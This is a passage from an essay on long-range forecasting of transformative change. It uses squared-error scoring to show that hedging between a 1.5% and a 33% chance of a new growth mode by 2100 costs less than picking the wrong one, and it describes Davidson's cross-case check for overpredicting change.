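A forecaster who knows about the fallacy may start to expect too much change. Kahn and Wiener also expected too much in 1967, as did the experts who forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. In the backtest above, someone in 1973 who had just seen forecasters miss the post-war boom would have done better to forecast slower growth than the latest trend.

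The squared-error score used in Tetlock's long-range study can measure the harm from overcorrecting. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, her average score is worse than the best possible by (p − q)². Suppose the true chance of a new growth mode by 2100 is either 1.5% or 33%. If she picks the wrong one, her average score is about 0.10 worse than the best possible. If she can't decide between them and says 17%, it is only about 0.025 worse in either case. Mixing the two estimates is therefore reasonable for accuracy, though someone who would suffer far more from underestimating the chance than from overestimating it may want to prepare as if it were higher than 17%.

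A forecaster can also check whether her method would predict too much change if she applied it to other cases. Davidson imagines that scientists are now trying to build ten technologies that could each transform the world. If each had a 1-in-100 chance of success every year, one would arrive about every ten years. He expects them to arrive less often than that, and takes this as a reason to lower the chance he gives to any one of them.
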